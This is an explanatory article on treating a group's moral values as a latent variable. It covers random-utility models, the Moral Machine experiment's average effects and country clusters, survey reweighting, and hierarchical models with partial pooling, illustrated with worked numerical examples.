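# Representing a Group's Moral Values as a Latent Variable

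## What it means to treat a group's moral values as a hidden quantity

People speak of the values of a country, profession or community even though its members often disagree about what is right. Some researchers in psychology, economics and computer science estimate a group's values statistically. They ask many members of the group to decide moral cases, assume that the answers depend on values that cannot be observed directly, and infer those values from the answers. They express the estimate as a set of numbers that represents the group.

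Treating a group's moral values as hidden means inferring them from what its members choose. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online respondents which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, Patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents, had waited five years and would be able to work ten hours after the operation. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited seven years, would be able to work 30 hours and was overweight. About 63 percent of respondents chose Patient A and about 37 percent chose Patient B.

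"The group's values" could mean the majority's verdict, that A should have the kidney. It could also mean the importance that members give, on average, to years of life, dependents and waiting time, or the whole spread of opinion among them, including the minority's. Some people would say that a group has values of its own, which it might reach by deliberating together and which can't be found by averaging members' private answers. Most of the statistical work uses the average, alone or with the spread, so both need exact definitions.

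### Moral weights and the chance of a choice

Moral weights are numbers that measure how much each morally relevant feature of an option counts in a person's choice. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) computes an option's value by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The difference in value between two options, written U, is the sum of the differences in their features, each multiplied by that feature's weight.

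The table does this for the kidney case with two imaginary respondents, Ruth and Omar. The weights are invented, and neither cares about body weight.

| Feature | A minus B | Ruth's weight | Omar's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | +5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Elderly dependents | +1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Years of waiting | −2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hours of work afterwards | −20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| U (difference in value) | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

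Ruth's weights favour A and Omar's favour B. Neither of them will answer that way every time, though, because people waver and because things outside the table also move them. A random-utility model allows for this: a person usually, but not always, chooses the option to which their weights give more value. In its most common version the chance of choosing A is

P = 1/(1 + e^(-U))

where e is the constant 2.718. When U is 0 the two options are level and the chance is one half. When U is 1, as for Ruth, e^(-1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives a chance of about 0.73. When U is 2 the chance is 0.88. Omar's U of −0.5 gives A a chance of 0.38. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, set out the assumption behind this logistic formula, which is that the unobserved part of each option's value varies independently and follows one particular distribution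 (the "extreme value" distribution).

The formula originated in psychology. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine drawing on earlier work in that field by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to build a practical version for forecasting whether people would travel by car, bus or train. He started from the idea that when tastes differ across a population, some people will choose one of two options and some the other, and the features of the options determine how many choose each.

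A 63 percent share can therefore mean two quite different things. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden illustrate the difference with an intelligence test in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). If 70 percent of people with a certain ability answer a question correctly, each of them may have a 0.7 chance of doing so, or 70 percent may always answer correctly and the rest never. In the kidney case, every respondent might have had a U of about 0.54, which gives a 0.63 chance of choosing A, or 63 percent of them might have been firmly for A.

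One round of answers cannot distinguish a chance shared by all respondents from lasting differences between them. Repeated answers help, so Boerstler and colleagues showed respondents the same pair up to twenty times over two weeks, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the features. If all respondents had shared a 0.63 chance of choosing a given patient, each would have given their more frequent answer in about two thirds of the showings. The measured figure was 86 percent, so most of the split probably came from lasting differences between people. This is not quite proof, because respondents may have remembered the pair and repeated their earlier answers. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a clean test would require erasing each person's memory between answers.

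### Mean, variance, covariance and what the answers can settle

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers do not observe directly but infer from the answers or choices it is assumed to produce. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, prefers a minimal definition, under which a variable is latent if the sample contains no values of it for at least some cases. Temperature was latent in this sense before there were accurate thermometers. Bollen adds that the cases may be individuals or groups. Ruth's weights are latent properties of an individual. The average weight in a country is a fixed number in a study of that country alone, and becomes a variable when a study compares many countries.

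The group mean is the average of the members' weights for each feature. For Ruth and Omar, it is 0.15 for a year of life, 0.4 for a dependent, 0.2 for a year of waiting and 0.025 for an hour of work. A person with exactly these weights would have a U of 0.25 and would choose A with probability 0.56. Neither member has these weights or is nearly indifferent, since Ruth leans clearly toward A and Omar toward B.

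Variance measures how widely the members' weights on one feature spread around the mean. Here it is zero for dependents, because the two members agree, and positive for years of life and for hours of work. Covariance measures whether members who put more weight on one feature also tend to put more on another. Ruth puts more weight on years of life and less on work, so the covariance between those two features is negative. Kim and colleagues give an example of positive covariance, in which people in a culture that highly values infants should also highly value pregnancy. Even together, mean, variance and covariance can miss how a group's weights are distributed. If half the members give work hours no weight and the other half give them a great deal, a model that sorts respondents into hidden types, called latent classes, will describe the group better.

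*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a child could learn a society's morals from watching a few people. In the model, each person's weights come from a distribution belonging to that person's group. The learner does not know the group's average in advance and must infer it along with the individuals' weights. Through partial pooling, what the learner knows about the group helps it estimate the weights of a member who has given few answers.

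Each of these numbers is identified if unlimited answers of the same kind would fix it at one value. A lack of identification is a worse problem than a small sample because, as Bollen puts it, nobody could tell the true value from false ones even with data on the entire population.

The size of a person's moral weights is the standard example of something that choices alone can't determine. Suppose one respondent chooses A with a probability of 0.73 and another with a probability of 0.88. The second may care twice as much about every feature, or may care exactly as much and answer with half the randomness. Hess and Train show that these two descriptions are the same equation written in two ways, because value has no natural unit. Researchers therefore have to choose a scale. Kim and colleagues fix the amount of randomness and leave the size of the weights free. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues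 make each person's weights add up to one and use a separate parameter for the randomness. The ratios between weights are the same under either choice, so researchers can meaningfully report that one extra dependent counts as much for Ruth as two more years of life. But if they report only that one country's weights are larger than another's, the difference may just mean that people in the first country answered more consistently.

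The same problem affects covariance. If some members answer more consistently than others, all of their estimated weights will be larger, so the weights will appear correlated across the group even if no moral idea connects them. Hess and Train conclude that no model in this family can separate that effect from real connections between values.

Researchers also disagree about what a latent variable is. Borsboom and colleagues argue that it makes sense to talk of estimating one only if it has a true value, since otherwise no estimate could be wrong. They contrast latent variables with quantities that researchers construct from their measurements, such as socioeconomic status, which can help predict health without existing apart from those measurements. A group mean seems closer to these constructed quantities. If Ruth and Omar really have weights, the average of those weights has a true value,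 but that doesn't show that a shared norm made them answer as they did.

### Four sources of disagreement

When two members of a group give different answers, the simplest explanation is that they hold different values. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. The participants gave quite different importance to the same features and combined them in different ways. Half of them used cut-offs or other rules that a weighted sum does not capture. For example, a person might count waiting time only once it passes a certain length. A moral weight can at best approximate how such a person decides.

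People with the same values can still disagree because their beliefs differ. A description that lists "two elderly dependents" leaves out whether anyone else could look after them, so each respondent has to assume an answer. Keswani and colleagues' interviewees filled such gaps with different assumptions, and six of the 20 were unsure of their judgments and said that more information about the patients might change them. These differences in belief also make values hard to identify from choices. A weight of 0.4 on dependents can come from someone who cares moderately about the elderly and believes that these two would be left without help, or from someone who cares twice as much but thinks the harm is half as likely. Their choices would look identical, and only questions about their beliefs could tell them apart.

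People also interpret the same question differently. Some people Keswani and colleagues interviewed took a patient's working hours as a sign of quality of life. Others might take them as a measure of the patient's future contribution to society, in which case a weight on "hours of work" averages two unrelated concerns. The verb also matters, because asking who *should* get the kidney, as Boerstler and colleagues did, is different from asking respondents who they *would* give it to.

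The remaining source is random error: the same person, with the same values, beliefs and reading, answers differently on another day. In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs about 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard. On the easy pairs repeated in the larger study, they were consistent more than 99 percent of the time. Some respondents hardly ever changed their answers, while others often did. This inconsistency may not all have been error. Models fitted to one session made noticeably different predictions from models fitted to another, which suggests that some people had changed how they decided, and four of Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviewees changed their opinions during a single conversation.

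If a model contains only weights and randomness, differences in belief or interpretation will appear as differences in values when they correlate with the listed features, and as noise when they do not.

### Three uses of a group-level number

People can use the same number to describe the members of a group, predict what one of them will choose, or decide on behalf of all of them. Each use has its own test, and success at one does not establish success at the others.

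A description is good if it matches the population, and McFadden's best-known forecast matched it closely. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, his team predicted that it would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. But McFadden admitted in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus.

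Researchers test a model's predictions against the answers of particular people, preferably answers they held back when fitting the model. In the kidney case, a forecaster who knew only the group's verdict would guess A every time and be wrong in 37 percent of cases. One who knew each respondent's usual answer would be wrong in about 14 percent. A model can pass this test, too, without describing how anyone thinks. Borsboom and colleagues insist that we can learn almost nothing about the process inside one person from a model of differences between people. Weinberger objected that a latent variable that causes anything must do so within the person. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credited Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

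Knowing a group's values accurately does not determine how to decide for everyone in it. Suppose the mean weights in the kidney case were known exactly and favoured A. Someone would still have to say why the mean should bind the 37 percent who chose B, whether strong feelings should count for more than mild ones, whether answers based on mistaken beliefs should count at all, and whose answers should be included in the average. A lottery between the two patients would also be consistent with the data. Kim and colleagues' model describes a group and predicts its members' choices, but they left out how to combine the members' values into a decision and pointed to other researchers' work for that step.

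## The Moral Machine survey and the averages it gives for countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, estimated the moral preferences of 130 countries from answers people gave on a website about self-driving cars. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The site asked "What should the self-driving car do?", and visitors had to pick one of the two outcomes. Between June 2016 and December 2017, the researchers collected 39.61 million of these decisions in ten languages, from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Kim and colleagues fitted their Bayesian model to some of the data, and another team used the data to build an automated voting system.

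### The thirteen dilemmas of a session

Visitors judged the dilemmas in sessions of 13. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 possible characters, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the dilemmas tested six features, two for each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, younger or older, female or male, fit or overweight, and higher or lower social status. The thirteenth was generated completely at random.

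In every dilemma, a computer program also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether both groups were pedestrians or one was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor would almost never see the same one twice. Unlike Boerstler and colleagues' repeated kidney pairs, the data can't show how often people changed their minds.

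One dilemma shows why a single answer is hard to interpret. If the car stayed on course, it would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerved, it would kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A visitor who saved the passengers might have cared about the passengers' ages, the pedestrians breaking the law, or a car's duty to the people inside it.

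### From single choices to an average effect

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, in which respondents choose between options that differ in several randomly assigned features, to separate the effects of the features. They estimated the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the chance that respondents choose an option when one of its features changes, averaged over respondents and over the other features. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) had proposed the AMCE in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* and applied it to voters' choices and to attitudes toward immigrants.

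The researchers calculate the AMCE for age from the dilemmas that set younger characters against older ones. Each dilemma gives two records, one per group, scored 1 if the visitor spared that group and 0 if not. The AMCE is the proportion of 1s among the younger groups' records minus the proportion among the older groups' records.

This simple subtraction works because of randomization. Younger and older groups were inside the car about equally often and crossed illegally about equally often, so these features cancel out. But the program showed dilemmas without traffic signals more often than dilemmas with them, so Awad and colleagues gave the dilemmas with signals more weight. They compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without signals, because a passenger can't cross the road illegally.

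The AMCE for age was 0.49. Because visitors had to spare exactly one of the two groups, this difference means that they spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time and the older group about 25 percent.

Unlike a moral weight, an AMCE is a difference between two proportions, so it has a natural unit, probability, and does not depend on people adding up features in their heads. Inconsistent answers affect both measures. If one answer in ten were a random click, every AMCE would shrink by a tenth.

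The method also assumes that visitors' answers don't depend on the dilemmas they have already seen or on which side of the screen a group appears. Awad and colleagues tested this by calculating the effects separately for each of the 13 positions in a session and for each side of the screen. The differences were small, and none of the effects changed direction.

### Preferences worldwide and within demographic groups

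The three largest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The next largest were for sparing people who crossed legally, people of higher status, the fit, females, and pedestrians over passengers. The smallest effect, 0.06, was for letting the car stay on course, so visitors chose inaction about 53 percent of the time. The researchers also compared single characters using the completely random dilemmas. A girl's chance of survival was 15 percentage points higher than that of an adult man or woman, and a cat's was 16 points lower.

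Awad and colleagues compared these results with rules that a German ethics commission proposed for automated driving in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as visitors did, and left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But it wanted to prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with visitors' preference for sparing the young (an effect of 0.49). The researchers wrote that officials need not follow public opinion, but that those who refuse to favour children will have to explain why and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

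Of the visitors, 492,921 also completed an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these six characteristics reversed a preference. For instance, men and women both tended to spare females, but women did so more strongly. When the researchers put all six characteristics into one regression, every effect was below 0.1. Two of the most notable were that men were less inclined to spare females, by 0.06, and that more religious people were more inclined to spare humans, by 0.09 for each standard deviation of religiosity. The published article prints these two numbers as percentages (0.06% and 0.09%), but regressions of this type normally give fractions, which would make the differences 6 and 9 percentage points.

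The researchers concluded that such variation is of theoretical interest but not essential for policymakers. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares the averages of demographic groups. Men and women can have nearly the same average while the members of each group disagree widely. With an age effect of 0.49, a quarter of choices still go the other way, and gender and income do little to predict which visitors made them.

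### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues kept the 130 with at least 100 respondents. These samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. They calculated nine AMCEs for each country and rescaled each one to show how many standard deviations it was above or below the mean across countries.

They then sorted the countries by hierarchical clustering. The procedure starts with every country on its own, and at each step merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation inside groups. It produces a tree, which the researchers divided into three clusters:

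| Cluster | Some of its members | How its averages differ |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, many European countries | Stronger preference for humans over pets than in the Southern cluster |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, people of higher status, females and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

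All three clusters had similar preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers (weak) and people who crossed legally (moderate). The same clusters appeared when the researchers used only the answers of people who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so language differences probably did not create the clusters.

Because of the rescaling, "weaker" means weaker than in the average country, so a country can be well below average on sparing the young even if its respondents usually spare them. Rescaling also makes all nine features count equally in the sorting, including those on which countries barely differ. The procedure uses only each country's averages, so it can't distinguish a country where nearly everyone holds moderate views from one with two opposed camps and the same averages.

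The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its AMCEs differed from the American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly (0.41). Those in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives and for saving the young. The tendency to spare females was stronger where women had better prospects of health and survival (0.29).

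Awad and colleagues took these patterns as a sign that their data were reliable even though the sample was self-selected. The patterns do make it unlikely that the differences between countries are pure noise. They are weaker evidence of how strong any country's preferences are. If every country's sample were skewed in the same direction, for example toward young men, the averages could all be wrong even if the ranking of countries were right.

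### How an average effect can oppose a majority

The AMCE can favour pedestrians even when most people would rather spare passengers. For example, suppose five respondents choose between options that vary independently in two ways: whether they spare pedestrians or passengers, and whether they save more lives or fewer. Two respondents look first at who is spared, prefer pedestrians, and use the number of lives only to break ties. The other three look first at the number of lives and break ties in favour of passengers.

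The table gives each option's Borda count, which is its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives it is compared with. Here, the alternative is drawn at random from the same four options. For the two respondents who put pedestrians first, the option that spares pedestrians and saves more lives beats the three others and has an even chance against a copy of itself, so its score is 3.5 divided by 4, or 0.875.

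| Option | Two respondents who put pedestrians first | Three respondents who put lives first |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, more lives | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Pedestrians, fewer lives | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Passengers, more lives | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Passengers, fewer lives | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Average for pedestrians | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Average for passengers | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Effect of sparing pedestrians | +0.5 | −0.25 |

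The AMCE of sparing pedestrians is the average of the five people's effects:

(2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.25)/5 = +0.05

The AMCE is positive for pedestrians, even though three of the five respondents choose the passengers when both options save the same number of lives. This is because the two who prefer pedestrians always choose them over passengers, whatever the numbers, while the three who prefer passengers act on that preference only to break ties.

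The result also depends on which dilemmas the respondents see. In the example, half of the pairs set pedestrians against pedestrians or passengers against passengers. The Moral Machine effect for pedestrians comes only from dilemmas that set them against passengers, and with only such pairs the five people's AMCE doubles to +0.10. Awad and colleagues noted that if they had included dilemmas between similar groups in equal numbers, five of their nine effects would have been about half as large.

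The mix of dilemmas can even change the sign of the AMCE. Suppose that every pair sets pedestrians against passengers, and that the two groups are equally large in a share t of the pairs. The two respondents who put pedestrians first then have an effect of +1. The other three have an effect of −t, because they spare the passengers when the groups are equal and otherwise spare the larger group, which is the pedestrians half the time. The AMCE is therefore (2 − 3t)/5, which is +0.10 when t is one half and negative when t is above two thirds. In the Moral Machine, the two groups were always the same size in ten of the 13 dilemmas. If t were 10/13, the AMCE would be about −0.06, even though the five people's values had not changed.

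Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) raised this objection for the study of elections in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* They observed that political scientists often treat the results of conjoint experiments as majority preferences. They showed that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when every respondent chooses rationally.

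Other political scientists accept the arithmetic but defend the AMCE. They argue that people who study elections mostly want to know how a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, and the AMCE measures exactly that, whatever the voters' preferences look like. They also doubt that counting how many voters prefer a feature would be more useful. Most voters are right-handed and might favour a right-handed candidate over an otherwise identical left-handed one, but handedness would hardly matter in a contest between real candidates. The AMCE for handedness would be close to zero, which seems to describe its importance better. In practice, each respondent also usually answers too few questions for researchers to work out how many people prefer a given feature when all else is equal.

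The defence holds when the Moral Machine is used to describe choices. The AMCE for pedestrians measures how much more often visitors choose an outcome because it spares pedestrians, given the dilemmas on the site. It does not support the claim that most people in a country think cars should spare pedestrians, and it does not settle whether three people with a mild preference should prevail over two with a strong one.

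A reversal is much easier to produce with small effects than large ones. Suppose most visitors would save the older group if all else were equal, so their choices never favour the young on average. The minority would then have to produce the whole effect of 0.49. Since no one's effect can be larger than 1, at least 49 percent of visitors would have to spare the younger group every time, while the other 51 percent hardly let age influence them, which is very unlikely. A majority opposed to the average preference is quite possible for the weak preferences for inaction and for pedestrians.

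### Who visited the website

The Moral Machine's respondents were people who found the site and decided to play. Most of those who completed the survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues explained that testing nine features on representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been close to impossible. They warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

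One partial remedy is post-stratification, which reweights the answers so that each demographic group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Awad and colleagues tried this for the United States. They divided people into 300 cells by six age bands, two genders, five income bands and five levels of education, and used census data to find each cell's share of the population. If a cell held 10 percent of the American respondents but only 2 percent of the population, each answer from it would get a fifth of its original weight. The researchers dropped 20 cells that had no respondents, which together held less than 4 percent of the people in the census data. The reweighting made little difference except to the weak preference for pedestrians, and the five strongest effects kept their order.

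Simple weighting becomes unreliable when a cell contains only a handful of people, because their answers represent everyone in that cell of the population. Statisticians can deal with this by using multilevel regression with post-stratification. They first fit a hierarchical model that predicts answers from age, gender, education and other recorded characteristics. When a cell has few respondents, the model uses partial pooling to combine their answers with the pattern in the rest of the data, and it can make a prediction even for an empty cell. Statisticians then average the predictions, weighting each cell by its size in the census.

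Both methods assume that the people who took part resemble the people in the same cell who did not. Suppose that women in their thirties who visited the site spared the younger group 75 percent of the time, but that women of the same age, income and education who never visited would have done so 60 percent of the time. Even if women in their thirties are given the correct weight, the estimate for them will still be 15 points too high. Census data cannot reveal this error, because a census does not record people's interest in moral dilemmas. Detecting it requires answers from people who would not have visited the site on their own, for instance from a random sample of the population.

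Awad and colleagues treated their respondents as representative of a different population, people who are comfortable with technology and interested in self-driving cars. These people are more likely to be early buyers, so their preferences might help a manufacturer predict whether its first customers would accept a car's rules. But the cars can also kill pedestrians who never buy one, and choosing a rule on their behalf would require a sample that includes them.

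A further problem with the worldwide averages is deciding how much each country should count. The published figures weight each country by how many of its people visited the site. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count as much as China, and weighting by population would let a few very large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues considered all three options and found each defensible but open to criticism.

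### The missing option of equal treatment

A visitor who thought that a car should ignore people's age could not choose that policy, because every dilemma about age required either a younger or an older group to die. Visitors could still follow a rule that ignored who was in danger, and Awad and colleagues give the example of always letting the car go straight on. Over many dilemmas, this rule would spare younger and older groups equally often. Few people seem to have followed it. If all the other visitors had been evenly split between staying and swerving, the inaction effect of 0.06 would mean that about 6 percent followed the rule.

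The remaining 94 percent did not necessarily want cars to discriminate. A person who believes that cars should treat everyone alike may still click to save the children when the groups on the screen differ only in age. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when people could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally, most chose that option for age, gender and social status.

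The two results are compatible. Suppose 80 percent of visitors would prefer cars to ignore age, but when they have to choose, they spare the younger group 68 percent of the time. The other 20 percent always spare the younger group. Together they would spare it about 74 percent of the time, which gives an AMCE of 0.49, the same as in the Moral Machine. Yet 80 percent of these people would support the German commission's ban on distinctions by age.

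## A hierarchical model that infers a group's values and each member's together

A country's averages from the Moral Machine don't show how much its people differ from one another. A hierarchical model estimates a group's average weights, each member's weights and how much members vary around the average, all from the same answers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed such a model to explain how children learn morals, and a year later Kim and colleagues adapted it to the Moral Machine.

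### Learning a society's morals from a few people

A child sees only some of the moral decisions that a few adults make, and must infer from them what to expect in situations nobody has yet faced. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the child does this by learning how much adults care about different kinds of relationship. Their model has six: oneself, kin, members of one's own group, all people, people one exchanges favours with, and members of a wider circle of cooperators. The weight an adult gives to someone's welfare is the sum of the weights of the relationships that connect them. If an adult gives a weight of 0.3 to kin, 0.2 to group members and 0.1 to all people, a sister in the same group gets 0.6 and a stranger from another group gets 0.1. A child who has learned these three weights can guess how the adult would treat a cousin the child has never met.

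Because the child also infers the group's average, watching one adult changes its guesses about the others. The researchers simulated this with two groups of ten agents. The learner mostly saw its own relatives and group members act. After observing 500 to 2,000 decisions, it had good estimates of their weights but was still quite unsure about the other group's.

The simulation shows that a learner could succeed in this way if people's values had the structure the model assumes, but not that children learn like this. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their exact mathematical choices provisional. They did not let the weights on different relationships correlate. They also kept the spread within groups fixed, so their learner could not discover that one group was more divided than another.

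Their theory gives a reason to treat a group's average as more than a statistical summary. Children in the model move their weights toward those of the people they care about, so the weights of a society's members become more similar over generations. Kim and colleagues call the group mean a "group norm", but their model leaves out this learning process. It would fit equally well if the members of a group had formed similar opinions independently.

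### From characters to moral weights

Kim and colleagues describe each outcome of a dilemma by whom it saves, using 24 entries that count the 20 types of character and record circumstances such as crossing on red. A fixed table of zeros and ones then turns these entries into 18 more abstract features, such as "old", "young", "female" and "doctor". In the dilemma with three elderly pedestrians, the two men and the woman become a 3 for "old" and a 1 for "female". Because characters share features, a respondent's answer about a female doctor also helps predict how they would treat a female athlete.

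Suppose a respondent gives a weight of 0.3 to each old person, 1.0 to each young person, 0.1 to each female, −0.4 to each person crossing on red, and 0 to the other features. Swerving saves three old pedestrians, one of them female, who are all crossing on red, so its value is 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. Saving the passengers, a man, a woman and a boy, has a value of 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1. The difference, U, is −0.2 − 1.1 = −1.3, and the logistic formula gives a 0.21 chance that this respondent will swerve.

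The hierarchical part of the model is an assumption about where each respondent's weights come from:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_i is the list of respondent i's 18 weights, w_g is the list of the group's 18 means, and Σ_g is a table of 18 variances and 153 covariances. The formula means that members' weights follow a bell-shaped distribution around the group mean. Fitting the model means finding combinations of individual weights, means and covariances that are probable given the answers. A combination is more probable if the individual weights explain what people chose and are likely under the group distribution.

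The covariances let the model use evidence about one feature's weight to estimate another's. Suppose the weights on infancy and pregnancy each have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.20. If a member's weight on infancy is 0.5 above the group mean, the best guess for their weight on pregnancy is 0.5 × 0.20/0.25, or 0.4, above the group mean for pregnancy. The model can make this guess even for a member who has never judged a dilemma involving a pregnant woman.

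Kim and colleagues give infancy and pregnancy as an example of what a *culture* values together. But Σ_g describes how members of one group differ, and a pattern among members need not hold among cultures. In every country, the people who care most about infants might also care most about pregnant women, while the countries with the highest average for infants had the lowest for pregnancy. The researchers connect the two patterns by assuming, before seeing any answers, that group means vary around zero with the same variances and covariances as members have around their group's mean. This has the same effect as adding one member to each group whose weights are all zero. The added member has little influence on the mean of a group with 99 respondents, but at least a fifth of the influence in a group with four.

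### Partial pooling and the dissenter

Thirteen answers, each a choice between two outcomes, cannot determine a respondent's 18 weights. They may not determine even one. If a respondent spares the younger group every time, a larger weight on youth always fits slightly better, so there is no best estimate. The model solves this by partial pooling, which estimates each person's weights from both their own answers and the group's distribution.

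The arithmetic is simple if a person's own answers are treated as giving an estimate with a normally distributed error. Each source then counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the group's mean weight on sparing the young is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 among members, and one member's own answers suggest a weight of −0.2, a slight preference for sparing the old. If the error variance of those answers is 1, the group has a precision of 4 and the answers have a precision of 1:

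(4 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.2))/5 = 0.76

If more answers cut the error variance to 0.1, their precision rises to 10:

(4 × 1.0 + 10 × (−0.2))/14 = 0.14

The table adds a third case and shows what the model would predict in a dilemma whose two options differ only by one unit of this feature.

| Error variance of the member's answers | Share of the estimate from those answers | Combined estimate | Predicted chance of sparing the younger side |
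|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 86% | −0.03 | 0.49 |

Suppose the member's true weight is −0.2, which gives them a 0.45 chance of sparing the younger side. With few answers, the model's estimate makes this dissenter look like someone who mildly agrees with the group. The estimate becomes negative only when the error variance falls below 0.05. Error variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so if eight answers gave a variance of 1, it would take more than 160 answers for the estimate to become negative.

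Even so, 0.76 is a reasonable guess. Most members whose answers point to −0.2 have true weights closer to the group mean, and their few answers came out low by chance. Across the group, the pooled estimates have an average squared error of 0.2, compared with 1 for estimates that use only each member's own answers. Members near the mean get nearly all of this benefit. For members whose true weight is −0.2, the average squared error is 0.96, hardly better than without pooling, and for members further from the mean, pooling makes the estimates worse.

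Pooling can also hide a minority when members are counted by their estimated weights. In this group, about 230 members in every 10,000 have a weight below zero. But when the error variance is 1, the pooled estimates have a variance of only 0.05, a fifth of the true variance, and almost none of them fall below zero, so the group would look unanimous. The estimated group variance of 0.25 implies about the right number of dissenters, but doesn't show which members they are.

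### The Danish sample and the prediction test

Kim and colleagues illustrated the model with 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents in Denmark. The model estimated 1,782 individual weights, 18 means and 171 variances and covariances, so there were more unknowns than answers. Pooling and the prior assumptions make this possible, but as a result much of each person's profile comes from the group. The researchers published three respondents' profiles to show how Danes differ, but the real differences are probably larger because pooling pulls profiles toward the mean.

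To test predictions, they took 10,000 random respondents from the website and kept the first 13 answers of each. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to eight answers per person and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Each character | One set for everyone |
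| Benchmark 2 | Each abstract feature | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 3 | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, with no link between people |
| Hierarchical model | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person, linked through the group |

As the samples grew, the hierarchical model and the first two benchmarks predicted better. Benchmark 3 did not improve, because it learns nothing about one person from another. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's lead over Benchmark 2 to letting people differ, and its lead over Benchmark 3 to learning about the group. The second attribution is less certain than they suggest, because Benchmark 3 also lacks covariances. Part of that lead may come from using one of a person's weights to predict another.

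The researchers treated each random sample of visitors as a single group, whatever countries the visitors came from. The test shows that pooling helps even among people who may share little except having visited the same website, but it provides no evidence that Denmark or any other country has its own norms. To test for national norms, researchers could group the same respondents first by country and then into random groups of the same sizes, and compare how well each grouping predicts answers they had held back. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention the rival assumption that a learner infers one average for all people.

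*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) follows Kim and colleagues in giving each country a list of weights, and uses 137 countries as voters. But it fits 24 weights directly to each country's combined answers, without individual weights or any measure of spread. Each country votes for the option with the higher value under its weights, and its vote counts the same whether the difference is small or large. The study left out countries whose weights reproduced fewer than half of the answers used to fit them, a very lenient threshold because a coin toss would get about half of them right.

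### Groups with more than one peak

A normal distribution has a single peak at its mean. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a paper on consumer choice, economists and marketing researchers usually assume this distribution when they let people's weights vary. Hess and Train point out that random-utility models with varying weights can in principle approximate any distribution of preferences. The restriction arises because the researcher has to choose a shape before fitting the model.

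The choice of distribution matters most for a divided group. Suppose half the members have a weight of −1 on some feature and half have a weight of +1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1. A normal distribution with these values puts 38 percent of members between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are none. Partial pooling would pull the estimates for both camps toward 0, which represents indifference, whereas a latent-class model would estimate which camp each person belonged to.

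With only a few answers per person, it is hard to tell which shape is right, because someone who wavers and someone with firm views can give the same answers. Longer records help, and an estimate based on a hundred answers relies much less on the group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses only Moral Machine respondents who gave between 100 and 500 answers, after screening out bots. But a hundred answers take about eight sessions, and people who judge that many dilemmas for fun may not be typical even of the site's visitors.

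### Values that do not simply add up

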